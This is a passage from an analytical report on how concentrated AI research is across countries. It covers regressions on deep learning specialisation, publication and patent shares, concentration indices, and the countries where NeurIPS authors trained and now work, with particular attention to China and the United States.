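*S*₁ = β₀ + β₁*S*₀ + β₂*R* + β₃*B* + β₄(*R* × *B*) + β₅(*R* × *T*) + β₆*A* + β₇*China* + ε

*S*₀ and *S*₁ are a region's specialisation in deep learning before and after 2012. *R* is its earlier specialisation in related research, and *B* is its earlier specialisation in related industries. *T* is the total activity of its technology companies, and *A* is its total research output on arXiv. *China* is 1 for Chinese regions and 0 for others, and ε is the model's error term. All the variables except *China* appear to be measured in standard deviations.

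| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning specialisation before 2012 (*S*₀) | 0.126 | 0.043 |
| Related research (*R*) | 0.006 | 0.084 |
| Related industry (*B*) | −0.135 | 0.090 |
| Related research × related industry | 0.229 | 0.111 |
| Related research × all technology companies | 0.207 | 0.080 |
| Total research output (*A*) | −0.083 | 0.081 |
| Chinese region | 1.586 | 0.212 |

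Both combinations of research and industry have clearly positive coefficients, while related research alone has a coefficient close to zero. This supports the idea that research and industry reinforce each other. If they do, funding university research would not be enough for a country hoping to enter unless local companies could use the results. But Klinger and colleagues concede that they can't establish cause and effect. Good universities, available finance or helpful government policy could attract both the researchers and the companies.

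Regions that specialised in deep learning before 2012 also tended to do so afterwards, but the link is weak. A region one standard deviation more specialised in the early period was about 0.13 standard deviations more specialised in the later one. In the 2019 revision, the simple correlation between the two periods is 0.16, so early specialisation accounts for less than 3% of the later differences between regions. Either the order of the regions changed a great deal around 2012, as the theory of an open window would predict, or the early figures were too noisy to be of much use.

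Chinese regions were about 1.6 standard deviations more specialised in deep learning than expected from the other predictors. Data, skills, infrastructure or government support could explain the difference, but the model includes none of them. Klinger and colleagues ran the same regression for other branches of computer science and found a strong Chinese advantage mainly in deep learning and computer vision. They suggest that China's large datasets and targeted policies favoured these subjects. Many papers belong to both fields, so the two results are not fully independent.

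The model explains only 16.5% of the variation in how much regions specialise in deep learning (an R-squared of 0.165). Most of that seems to come from the difference between China and everywhere else, since the correlation of 0.34 in the revised study would give an R-squared of about 0.12 on its own. The regression still gives some support for placing researchers near companies.

### Was the window really closing?

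Klinger and colleagues were cautious about their most quoted claim. In their conclusion they wrote only that it was unclear how far the window remained open. The 2019 revision repeats both the claim and this sentence word for word. When the study appeared in a journal in 2021, its abstract still said that the window might be closing, but it no longer said that new research hubs were becoming dominant.

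This caution is warranted because the top ten countries' share of all computer science papers on arXiv also fell and then rose, so the cause may have been unrelated to deep learning. More researchers were posting papers on arXiv during these years, and the mix of countries would have changed as they joined. Deep learning was more concentrated than computer science as a whole throughout the period, but this would be evidence that entry was closing only if the gap widened after 2012, and Klinger and colleagues do not report whether it did.

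Small numbers of papers may also explain part of the early volatility. The percentages in the study imply only about 1,000 deep learning papers before 2012, compared with more than 14,000 afterwards. Removing the less-cited half and dividing the rest among 50 countries and several years leaves most countries with at most a few papers a year. If a country has 50 better-cited computer science papers in a year when 3% of such papers worldwide are on deep learning, one deep learning paper gives it an index of 0.67 and three give it 2. If the country later has 300 papers and the world figure is 15%, it can expect about 45 deep learning papers, and chance will typically move its index by only about 0.14 in either direction. Countries' index values would therefore have moved closer together as the field grew, even if no country's real interest in deep learning had changed.

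Small numbers cannot explain the renewed rise in concentration. When papers are few, luck helps decide which countries make the top ten, which inflates their combined share. The growth in papers should therefore have lowered that share. The rise after 2012 is the firmest part of the evidence, and it may have been larger than the data show, since company papers are missing, if companies did a growing part of the research and kept their laboratories in the leading countries.

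Still, concentration can increase without closing entry. The top ten's share can rise while a newcomer replaces one of the ten, or because the two largest countries are growing quickly while dozens of small ones start from nothing. Finding out whether entry had become harder would require counting how many countries began serious deep learning research each year and how many kept it up. Klinger and colleagues' own results show Singapore and South Korea moving up in the same years that concentration grew.

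Their explanation also depends on the arrival of a dominant design, but they leave for further research what that design was and how stable it would be. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and computing power did come to dominate AI research, which is roughly what the theory requires. But deep learning is a broad family of methods, and its leading designs were still changing. The study's data end in 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Five years of data after 2012 is also a short record for a process that can last decades. The study's hypothesis about where the field was heading is reasonable, but only later publication data can test it.

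### Entry through applications

A country can also enter by applying deep learning to other subjects, which a study of computer science papers mostly misses. Klinger and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought AI gave many countries a chance to "leapfrog" the leaders "in some application areas". Bianchini and colleagues provide some evidence on this by searching Web of Science, which covers all the sciences, for deep learning terms they had compiled from arXiv papers.

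They found that the use of deep learning grew exponentially across all the sciences and all over the world, with different regions concentrating on different applications. Early applications tended to be interdisciplinary, but the work later moved into individual disciplines, which suggests that specialists were taking up the method themselves. A country with strong medical research, for example, might enter through medicine without first building a leading computer science department. This is compatible with Klinger and colleagues' results, since research on the methods could gather in a few countries while their use spread to many.

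The benefit to such a country is less certain. In the health sciences, Bianchini and colleagues found that papers using deep learning received more citations on average than others, but their success also varied more. These papers were less likely to combine knowledge from different fields in new ways. Bianchini and colleagues conclude that researchers were mainly using deep learning to cope with the growing mass of knowledge within their own fields. Using it this way helps a country's scientists but leaves the country dependent on methods that others develop.

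## 2013 to 2025: What later publication data say about concentration

Klinger and colleagues, whose data ended in 2017, suggested that the window for new entrants might be closing. Hung's finding that AI publications were more concentrated in 2024 and 2025 than in any other year since 2000 seems to support them. But most of the rise comes from China's growth, and papers from the rest of the world have, by most measures, become more evenly spread across countries.

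| Share of AI publications | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| United States | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| European Union (27) | 23.2% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
| India | 8.2% | 8.4% | 9.8% |
| Japan | 4.7% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| United Kingdom | 4.3% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| South Korea | 1.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Canada | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Singapore | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| All other countries | 22.1% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

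Most of China's gain came after 2020, including 5.5 percentage points in 2022. The American share recovered in the late 2010s and then fell by about a third. South Korea's share grew by 70% over the decade, from a low base, while Singapore's hardly changed.

### Three tests of concentration

Hung applied three tests to 12 "units", which are 11 countries and the European Union. The first is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

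HHI = Σ *sᵢ*²

Here *sᵢ* is unit *i*'s percentage of the papers published by all 12 units. Squaring the shares gives large ones extra weight. Four equal producers have an HHI of 2,500, but if one has 70% of the papers and the others have 10% each, the HHI is 5,200. The lowest possible HHI for 12 units is 833.

The other two tests come from research on whether poor economies catch up with rich ones. Sigma-convergence means that the spread of shares is narrowing. Hung measures the spread as the standard deviation of the shares' natural logarithms, so the gap between 1% and 2% counts as much as the gap between 10% and 20%. Beta-convergence means that small producers grow faster than large ones, which Hung tests with a regression:

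ln *s*ₜ − ln *s*ₜ₋₁ = α + β ln *s*ₜ₋₁ + ε

The left side is roughly the annual growth rate of a unit's share, and a negative β would mean that smaller producers tend to grow faster.

The HHI reached a peak in 2009, fell to its lowest value in 2016 and then climbed to its highest values in 2024 and 2025. From 2013 to 2025 it rose by about 63 points a year. The later year was more concentrated in 65 of the 78 possible pairs of years in that period, which would rarely happen by chance. Hung treats this result with caution because each year's HHI depends on the previous year's, which makes a trend look more certain than it is. Hung also chose the starting year after seeing a break in the data around 2012. There is no significant trend over the whole period from 2000.

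The spread of shares narrowed until 2015, when the standard deviation was about 0.94, and then widened to 1.155 by 2025. The regression gave a β of 0.0007 (standard error 0.0064), so there is no sign that small producers catch up, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out slow catching up. A β of −0.012 is within the usual margin of error. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's share would gain on it by almost 3% a year and roughly double its relative size in 25 years.

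Hung's sample is a bigger problem for studying new entrants. Hung selected countries that had led consistently since 2000, so the "small producers" in the regression are established ones such as Singapore and Canada. A country that took up AI research in 2015 isn't included. France, Germany and Spain also appear twice, once on their own and once within the EU. When Hung left out the three separate entries, concentration still rose after the mid-2010s, but the spread of shares was narrower in 2025 (1.112) than in 2000 (1.179).

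### The same figures without China

Hung attributes the rise in concentration mainly to China. A simple check is to remove China, count EU members only within the EU, and rescale the remaining eight units' shares to total 100%. These eight published 45.6% of the world's AI papers in 2025, so the EU's 12.4% of the world total becomes 27.2% of the group's. The United States has 26.3% of the group's papers and India 21.6%. The squares of all eight shares add up to an HHI of 2,039.

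| HHI of AI publications | 2000 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine units, with China | 2,444 | 1,958 | 1,948 | 2,578 |
| Eight units, without China | 2,712 | 2,425 | 2,304 | 2,039 |
| Ten single countries, without China | 2,275 | 1,705 | 2,085 | 1,884 |

Between 2015 and 2025, concentration rose by about a third with China included but fell by about a sixth without it. The spread of the eight units' shares narrowed too, from 1.25 in 2000 to 1.03 in 2015 and 0.92 in 2025. This explains how Hung can report growing concentration while Stanford HAI describes AI research as "more geographically distributed".

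Most of the change since 2015 comes from the EU and India. The EU's share of the eight units' papers fell from 38% to 27%, and India's rose from 14% to 22%. The American share stayed at about 26%. South Korea's share more than doubled, to 6.6%, but is still too small to affect the index much.

The result depends partly on treating the EU as one producer. The last row of the table replaces the EU with France, Germany and Spain and leaves out its other members. Measured this way, concentration outside China rose between 2015 and 2020, when the American share was recovering, and then fell. Concentration has declined since 2000 and since 2020 under both treatments, but it has declined since 2015 only if the EU counts as one producer.

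The most direct evidence on entry comes from the countries outside Hung's sample. Their share of the world's AI papers fell from 22.1% in 2015 to 18.5% in 2025, but their share of papers from outside China rose from 14.5% in 2000 to 26.6% in 2015 and 28.8% in 2025. As a group, these smaller producers kept pace with everyone except China, although most of their gain came before 2015. Entry seems to have slowed but not stopped. The group total can't show whether new countries joined or the same ones grew.

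All of these figures are based on incomplete data. OpenAlex had not finished indexing 2025 papers when Hung downloaded them, and only about half of all AI papers have a known affiliation. An error in China's share affects the HHI especially strongly because the index squares each country's share.

A second database, Digital Science's Dimensions, gives a similar result. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises an analysis of Dimensions, which found that China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU combined. In Hung's figures, China was somewhat ahead of the three combined. Dimensions contained only 60,000 AI papers for that year, less than a quarter of Stanford HAI's total, so China's lead does not depend on a broad definition of AI. The research is also widely spread within China, where 156 institutions published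 more than 50 AI papers each.

### Citations and the most-cited papers

Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year. American institutions contributed to 64 of the papers from 2021 and 46 of those from 2024. China's number rose from 33 to 41 over the same period, with seven of the eight additional papers coming in 2024. Hong Kong, which Stanford HAI lists separately, had 15 in 2024. The MUFG bank newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026) adds Hong Kong's papers to China's and gets 56, more than the United States, but this total counts a paper twice if it has authors in both places.

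Australia had six of these papers in 2021, two in 2023 and 14 in 2024, and Singapore had six in 2024. Counts this variable are poor evidence of a trend. The list also uses whole counting, and the 2024 papers had authors in more countries, so several countries could gain credits without others losing any. The ten places on Stanford HAI's chart shared 119 credits in 2023 and 155 in 2024. The United States and China together held 71% of those credits in 2023 and 56% in 2024. This suggests that more countries are contributing to the best-known work, though often as partners on another country's paper.

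Broader citation measures give conflicting results about China's impact relative to its output. By Stanford HAI's count, China received 20.6% of AI citations in 2024, Europe 19.5% and the United States 12.6%. The citation shares of Europe and the United States were each more than 1.7 times their publication shares, compared with 1.2 times for China. In Hung's data, by contrast, China had about 48% of the 12 units' high-impact publications in 2025 but 38% of all their publications, while the United States and the EU had slightly smaller shares of high-impact publications than of all publications. India had about 8% of the high-impact publications and 13% of the total.

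The counting rule explains part of the disagreement, since whole counting gives the United States and Europe full credit for highly cited joint papers. The age of the papers probably matters more, because a paper from 2025 needed only one or two citations to count as high-impact. Hung's comparison therefore measures whose papers are cited almost immediately, which favours a large research community that cites its own recent work.

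Chinese researchers cite each other heavily. *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026), from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American economics institute, summarises Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao's study of 44 million papers in all fields. They found that 58% to 68% of citations to Chinese papers came from other Chinese papers. CSET's figure for highly cited Chinese AI papers, 65%, is within that range.

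Hung also reports that Chinese AI papers averaged about 38 citations in 2025 and American ones about 15. These averages are hard to believe for papers less than a year old, given that three quarters of AI papers receive less than one citation a year.

American papers are still more likely than Chinese or EU papers to be among the most cited. In computer and information sciences, 2.0% of American papers from 2022 were in the top 1% by citations, compared with 1.3% of Chinese papers and 1.2% of EU papers, according to NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), a US government statistical report. China could still have more such papers in total if it published more than about one and a half times as many papers overall as the United States.

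### Patents

Patents are far more concentrated than papers. China granted 74.2% of the world's AI patents in 2024 and the United States 12.1%, according to Stanford HAI. The American share was 42.8% in 2015. The two 2024 shares alone give an HHI above 5,600, compared with about 1,700 for AI papers in 2025, calculated from shares of the world total.

The United States leads in forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents. American patents received 51.9% of them and Chinese patents 29.8%. Stanford HAI contrasts the American figure with the country's 12.1% share of grants, but the two figures cover different periods. The citations are to patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and the United States had a much larger share of grants early in that period. Older patents have also had more time to collect citations. Patents mostly cite others from the same country, so the American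 total also depends partly on how many references American patents contain. The American lead in influence is probably real but smaller than the contrast implies.

China's total is also in doubt because many of its patents apply only in China. MUFG reports that applicants file fewer than 10% of China's generative AI patents internationally. Yet according to AAU, an association of American research universities, inventors in China also received more international AI patents than inventors in any other country. Both can be true because China's total is so large.

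Smaller countries do better relative to population. South Korea had 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, about twice as many as China and three times as many as the United States. Denmark has few AI patents, but many of them concern wind power and other energy technology, while American and Chinese patents are mostly about computing and data processing. Denmark appears to have entered through an industry in which it was already strong.

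### Is AI different from the rest of science?

National shares of papers across all fields of science and engineering follow much the same pattern as shares of AI papers, according to NCSES data, which also use fractional counting. Other sciences should not show this pattern if AI research became concentrated because deep learning had matured, as the theory behind the 2018 study predicts.

| Share of publications | All science, 2015 | All science, 2024 | AI, 2015 | AI, 2025 |
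|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 30.6% | 17.0% | 35.9% |
| United States | 19.1% | 12.5% | 15.6% | 12.0% |
| India | 4.2% | 7.3% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| Germany | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 4.4% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| Japan | 4.5% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| All other countries | 45.3% | 40.9% | 45.6% | 33.6% |

Among the six named countries, the HHI rose from 2,540 to 3,352 in all science and from 2,238 to 3,524 in AI. In 2022, China's share jumped by 3.2 percentage points in all science and 5.5 in AI. The totals for all science include AI papers, so the comparison isn't fully independent, but computer and information sciences as a whole make up only 14% of those totals.

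AI therefore became concentrated faster than science in general, but apparently for much the same reason, China's general expansion in research. China's share of world research and development spending rose from 5% in 2000 to 30% in 2024. China also has a large lead in subjects that deep learning did not create, with its institutions producing over 60% of breakthrough publications in materials engineering and physical chemistry, according to NBER. The maturing of deep learning may explain some of the extra concentration in AI, but publication counts can't separate its effect from that of China's general expansion.

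Fields differ in how open they have been to countries outside the rich world. *Convergence and Inequality in Research Globalization* (Mishra and Wang, 2021) compared 218 countries and territories from 1980 to 2019. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, high-income countries' share of papers fell from 94% to 69% in AI, from 92% to 59% in materials science, and from 96% to 77% in medicine.

China accounted for most of the change in AI. It published 20.6% of the papers in the 2010s, which leaves about a tenth for all other middle- and low-income countries. Across the sciences, Mishra and Wang found that upper-middle-income countries were catching up with rich ones, while lower-middle-income and low-income countries fell further behind. Their data under-represent papers in languages other than English.

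According to NBER, middle- and low-income countries other than China produced 21% of the world's scientific papers in 2022, about as many as the high-income EU members, but less than 7% of the papers in the top 5% of journals. India's position in AI is partly due to its focus on computer and information sciences, which make up 30% of its scientific papers.

### Entry by topic

National totals also don't show that countries take up AI one topic at a time. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted about 494,000 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and tracked which ones countries moved into. They treated two topics as closely related if the same people tended to write about both. They counted a country as specialised in a topic if its specialisation index for that topic was above 1.

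For each topic in which a country was not yet specialised, they calculated how much of the related research it already had:

Density = Σ *eₖ* φ*ₖ* / Σ φ*ₖ*

φ*ₖ* is how closely topic *k* is related to the new one, and *eₖ* is 1 if the country already specialises in topic *k* and 0 if it doesn't. If the φ values for all other topics add up to 40, and those for the country's existing specialities add up to 10, the density is 0.25. Comparing the 1990s, the 2000s and 2010–2021, Zhou and colleagues found that countries were much more likely to become specialised in topics with a high density. Papers close to a country's existing strengths were also more likely to be among the most cited.

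The finding is plausible, but the method may exaggerate it. The measure of relatedness seems to use papers from the whole period, so when a country's researchers move from one topic to another, their own papers make the two topics look more closely related.

The same data give some support to the idea that a dominant design emerged. The 150 topics became more equal in size until about 2012 and less equal afterwards, as deep learning grew. The United States specialised in a wide range of topics, China mainly in computer vision and some classical methods, and Japan in robotics. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey of 118,000 papers from early 2025 to early 2026, similarly reports that research in mainland China was the most focused on popular topics and that American research covered a wider range.

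Zhou and colleagues suggest that a country wanting to become strong in a topic should first build up related topics. Japan, for example, could move from robotics into related areas of AI. A country with almost no AI research has few such starting points, and would have to find them in neighbouring subjects or in local industry, as Denmark did with wind power.

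## 2019 to 2025: Where leading researchers work and with whom

More leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. The study, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, continues a series on NeurIPS authors that began with the 2018 conference (MacroPolo, 2019). MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, ran the series until it closed in 2025. The series is the longest record of where researchers trained, which publication counts do not show, and where they went on to work.

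### Whom the studies count

For the 2019 conference, MacroPolo drew 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and looked up their 675 authors on LinkedIn and on personal or university websites, as Sheehan and Zhuang explain in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). A researcher's origin is the country of their first degree, and their workplace is the country of their current institution. Both rules are rough, since a Korean who went to MIT as an undergraduate counts as American and a doctoral student counts as working at their university. Sheehan and Zhuang assign companies to the country of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counts towards the United States.

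NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang included all 10,280 authors whose careers they could trace from first degree to current employer, rather than drawing a small random sample. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from OpenReview, the conference's submission website, where researchers enter their own details. AI tools processed the data and people checked the results.

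### China overtakes the United States

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work elsewhere | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| First degree from elsewhere | 51% | 34% | 29% |

China gained share mostly from the United States, but also from the rest of the world. The two countries together employed 70% of the sample in 2019 and 75% in 2025. In 2025, continental Europe employed 6.9%, South Korea 4.7%, the United Kingdom 3.0% and Singapore 2.6%, according to 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean news report that gives many of the underlying counts.

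China now trains a larger share of these researchers and keeps more of those it trains. The two changes contributed about equally to its rise. Chinese graduates who stayed in China made up 26% of the sample in 2022 (46.3% × 56.6%) and 39% in 2025 (57.4% × 68.7%). If the proportion who stayed had not changed, the figure for 2025 would have been 32%.

The United States and South Korea keep a larger share of their graduates than China does. In 2025, 89% of researchers with an American first degree worked in the United States, and 77% of those with a South Korean first degree worked in South Korea, compared with 69% for China and 60% for Europe. In the previous edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), only a fifth of researchers with an Indian first degree worked in India, up from almost none in 2019.

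China leads as a workplace despite a large net loss of researchers. The 2025 sample includes 1,847 people who took a first degree in China and work abroad, and 118 who took one abroad and work in China, for a net loss of 1,729. The United States had 2,300 arrivals and 155 departures, a net gain of 2,145. These counts include anyone who now works outside the country of their first degree, so someone who emigrated in 1995 counts the same as someone who left last year.

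About 65% of the researchers working in the United States have a foreign first degree, compared with 3% of those working in China. For every researcher in China with an American degree, 30 researchers in the United States had a Chinese degree, down from 46 in 2022. China's lead so far depends almost entirely on its own graduates. It has been trying to recruit more foreigners with a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

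### Why more Chinese researchers stay

Ma and Yang suggest that Chinese graduates can find work more easily in China's growing AI industry and that American visa rules have kept many graduate students out. Ma also calls pay at Chinese AI companies "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, as The News International reports in *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Job opportunities and visa rules are both plausible explanations, but the counts don't measure how much each contributed.

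Few of the Chinese researchers who had already emigrated seem to have gone home. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and studied or worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One of the ten is Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The fall in the American share seems to come mainly from younger researchers who never left China.

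The staff of DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, fit this account. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that more than half had never studied or held a position outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had gone home, but this finding is nearly circular, because people who write papers for a Chinese company mostly live in China.

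### South Korea and Singapore

The ranking of institutions by number of authors changed even more than the ranking of countries. Google was first in 2022, with Microsoft and Meta also in the top ten. In 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University took the first two places, and Google was seventh and the only company left in the top ten. KAIST, a South Korean science university, rose from 15th to third. The National University of Singapore climbed from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, from 29th to 16th. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking, part of a wider European decline.

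South Korea's gains come from training and keeping its own researchers. Its universities gave a first degree to 5.7% of the sample, or about 586 researchers, and 77% of them stayed. They made up roughly 450 of the 487 researchers in the country. About 35 had come from abroad and some 130 had left, so South Korea was still a net exporter of leading researchers in the year that KAIST reached third place.

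### How firm is the reversal?

NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, and four times as many as in 2019. The American share of authors fell by a quarter between 2022 and 2025, but if the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers, about 60% more of them worked in the United States in 2025 than in 2022, and more than three times as many worked in China.

The growth also makes it harder to treat NeurIPS authors as an elite. MacroPolo took them to be roughly the top 20% of researchers because the conference accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. But an acceptance rate is a share of papers rather than researchers, and as submissions grow, the same rate admits more people every year. National shares can depend heavily on the cut-off. In the 2018 data, Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work and about 25% of the work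 in a broader upper tier. In 2022, far more of the top 2% still worked in the United States than in any other country.

The change in sampling method is a more serious problem. Ma and Yang could not trace 60% of the 2025 authors, and people who fill in a complete career history may differ from those who don't. China leads by 660 people in the sample, but an American lead of 4.3 percentage points among the 15,397 untraced authors would cancel that out.

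There is some reason to suspect that the sample contains too many Chinese graduates. *The Economist* did its own count of NeurIPS authors and found that 51% had started out in China in 2025, up from 29% in 2019, as reported in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site. Ma and Yang have 57%. We can reweight their sample so that Chinese graduates make up 51% of it, while keeping the same pattern of where each group works:

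- China: 0.51 × 68.7% + 0.49 × 2.7% = 36.4%
- United States: 0.51 × 21.2% + 0.49 × 51.7% = 36.1%

The share of Chinese graduates who work in each country is multiplied by 0.51, and the share of everyone else by 0.49. On these figures, the two countries were tied in 2025. That would still be a large change from 2022, but it would be too early to call China the leading workplace.

The starting point is also uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment gives the 2022 shares as 46% for the United States and 27% for China, while Sheehan and Zhuang report them from the earlier edition as 42% and 28%. With the earlier figures, the American share fell by 8 points instead of 12. The earlier edition would also reverse Ma and Yang's finding that Chinese graduates became a larger part of the American workforce. Their counts imply a rise from about 32% to 36%, but the earlier edition put the 2022 figure at 38%,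 according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which would make the change a small fall.

Company secrecy probably biases the count against the United States. A researcher who leaves an American university for an American company that publishes little stops appearing at NeurIPS but still works in the country. Such moves could be common, since 41 of the 87 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang found still at American institutions work for companies. Secrecy may also help explain why Google, Microsoft and Meta fell in the ranking, although universities could simply have grown faster.

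The people who build the leading models may also have different backgrounds from NeurIPS authors. 凤凰网 cites an analysis by *The Economist* in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, while about 36% of NeurIPS authors working in the United States have a Chinese first degree. The 凤凰网 article also mentions a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, so companies evidently differ.

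In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) counted the institutions on every accepted paper, which avoids the problem of missing career histories. They found that Chinese and American institutions accounted for a substantial share of the authorships in 2025, and that research was increasingly centred on Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco. They also point out that many leading authors hold both a university post and a company job. Any study that gives each person a single workplace leaves out one of the two.

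China's share rose from 11% in 2019 to more than a third in 2025, an increase too large for any of these problems to explain. It is less certain that China has passed the United States.

### Why Stanford HAI puts the United States first

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, describes the United States as having more AI talent than any other country. The ranking uses the Zeki data, which leave out China, so it does not contradict the NeurIPS counts. India comes second, with 50,460 AI authors and inventors, and Germany third, with 48,520.

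| Source of the count | Who is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | NeurIPS 2025 authors with a traceable career | 3,514 | 4,174 |
| Zeki, in Stanford HAI | People with AI research, datasets or models to their name | 220,520 | Not covered |
| Digital Science, in 凤凰网 | Active AI researchers | 14,000 | 51,000 |

Zeki's American total is almost 16 times Digital Science's, so the two define "AI researcher" very differently, and no single figure here shows which country has the most talent. Digital Science counted more active researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

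Stanford HAI also reports that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017, with a drop of 80% in the last year. The accompanying chart on its website shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow can fall because fewer people arrive or because more people leave, so the drop in arrivals alone may be smaller than 89%.

The numbers of people are small. The American net flow was 26.0 in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. These figures are 12-month averages and appear to be monthly, since every country's 2025 value is a whole number divided by 12. If so, the United States gained about 310 people in 2025, or 0.14% of the talent that Zeki counts there. A fall in migration on this scale would take many years to noticeably change the size of the American workforce.

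The United States can have both the largest net gain in the NeurIPS data and a collapsing inflow in Zeki's because the NeurIPS figure reflects decades of migration, while Zeki's covers a single year. If Zeki misses both people who work in China and moves to and from the country, its flow figures leave out the most important migration route.

### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers can also work with foreign colleagues without moving. The number of joint papers is a poor measure of how close two countries' research ties are, because large countries have more joint papers with almost every other country. In 2021, for example, researchers in France wrote 198 AI papers with colleagues in Italy and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia, but the joint papers made up 5% of Italy's international collaborations and 15% of Tunisia's.

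Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, deal with this by comparing each link with what chance would produce. They took 1,992,760 AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 from OpenAlex, along with 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year they built one network of joint papers and another of citations between countries. They then generated 500 random versions of each network, in which every country kept, on average, its number of partners and its total number of collaborations or citations, but its partners were otherwise random. The score for a pair of countries is:

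*z* = (*w* − E[*w*]) / σ[*w*]

Here *w* is the observed number of joint papers or citations, E[*w*] is its average across the random networks, and σ[*w*] is its standard deviation. In this model, the standard deviation of a busy link is about as large as its expected value, so a negative score for such a link shows roughly the fraction by which the pair falls short of that value. For example, if chance would give two countries 1,000 joint papers and they have 600, their score is about −0.4. They would need about 3,000 to score 2, the threshold Gallo and colleagues use for a significant link.

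In 2017–2021, the United States had significant collaborations with 46 countries across several continents, while China had them with only 17. China's partners were mostly neighbours or countries with which it has strong historical ties, such as Pakistan and Vietnam.

Since 2008, the two countries have written more AI papers together than any other pair, and the number has kept growing. But both this number and their citations to each other have grown more slowly than chance would predict. The shortfall has been widening since the 2000s, long before the visa restrictions and investigations of Chinese scientists that began around 2018, so those measures can't have started it. Two other ways of generating the random networks used to estimate chance gave the same result.

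Gallo and colleagues infer that China and the United States are "holding back" from working together, which is one possible interpretation. The random networks do not account for distance, language or cost, which could explain a constant shortfall but are less likely to explain a growing one. China may also have added new partners in Asia and the developing world faster than it expanded its work with Americans, which would lower the score even if neither country were avoiding the other.

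The study also tracks how the links of the 30 most productive countries with China and the United States changed between 2000 and 2021.

| Change in links, 2000–2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Germany, United Kingdom |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
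| Closer to both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands |

The third group is the least certain. Elsewhere, the study lists Australia and Spain among the countries that moved closer to both. Under one of the alternative methods, Australia again moves closer to both, and Russia moves away from the United States.

The table shows the direction in which countries' research ties changed, but not their allegiances. India's link with the United States weakened sharply but was still significant in 2017–2021. A country can move "further" from the United States while writing more papers with Americans every year, as China did. The papers end in 2021, so the results predate ChatGPT and most of the change in where NeurIPS authors work. Later politics could have strengthened these trends or reversed some of them.

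### What this means for small countries

A small country is more exposed than a large one when a partner changes its policy. If France stopped working with foreign researchers, Tunisia would lose about 15% of its AI collaborations and Italy about 5%. Working with more partners reduces this risk. The six countries that moved closer to both China and the United States show that, at least until 2021, a country did not have to choose between them. Gallo and colleagues think this position could be an advantage, but they do not test whether it leads to more or better research, and none of the six countries is a newcomer to science.

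Both large partners have also become harder to work with. Besides its visa restrictions, the United States has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which many foreign specialists use, according to Stan. The News International reports that China has restricted foreign travel since September 2026 for people who breach its export controls. Students and visiting researchers often link a small country's laboratories to foreign ones, so rules like these can affect joint research even when they have another purpose.

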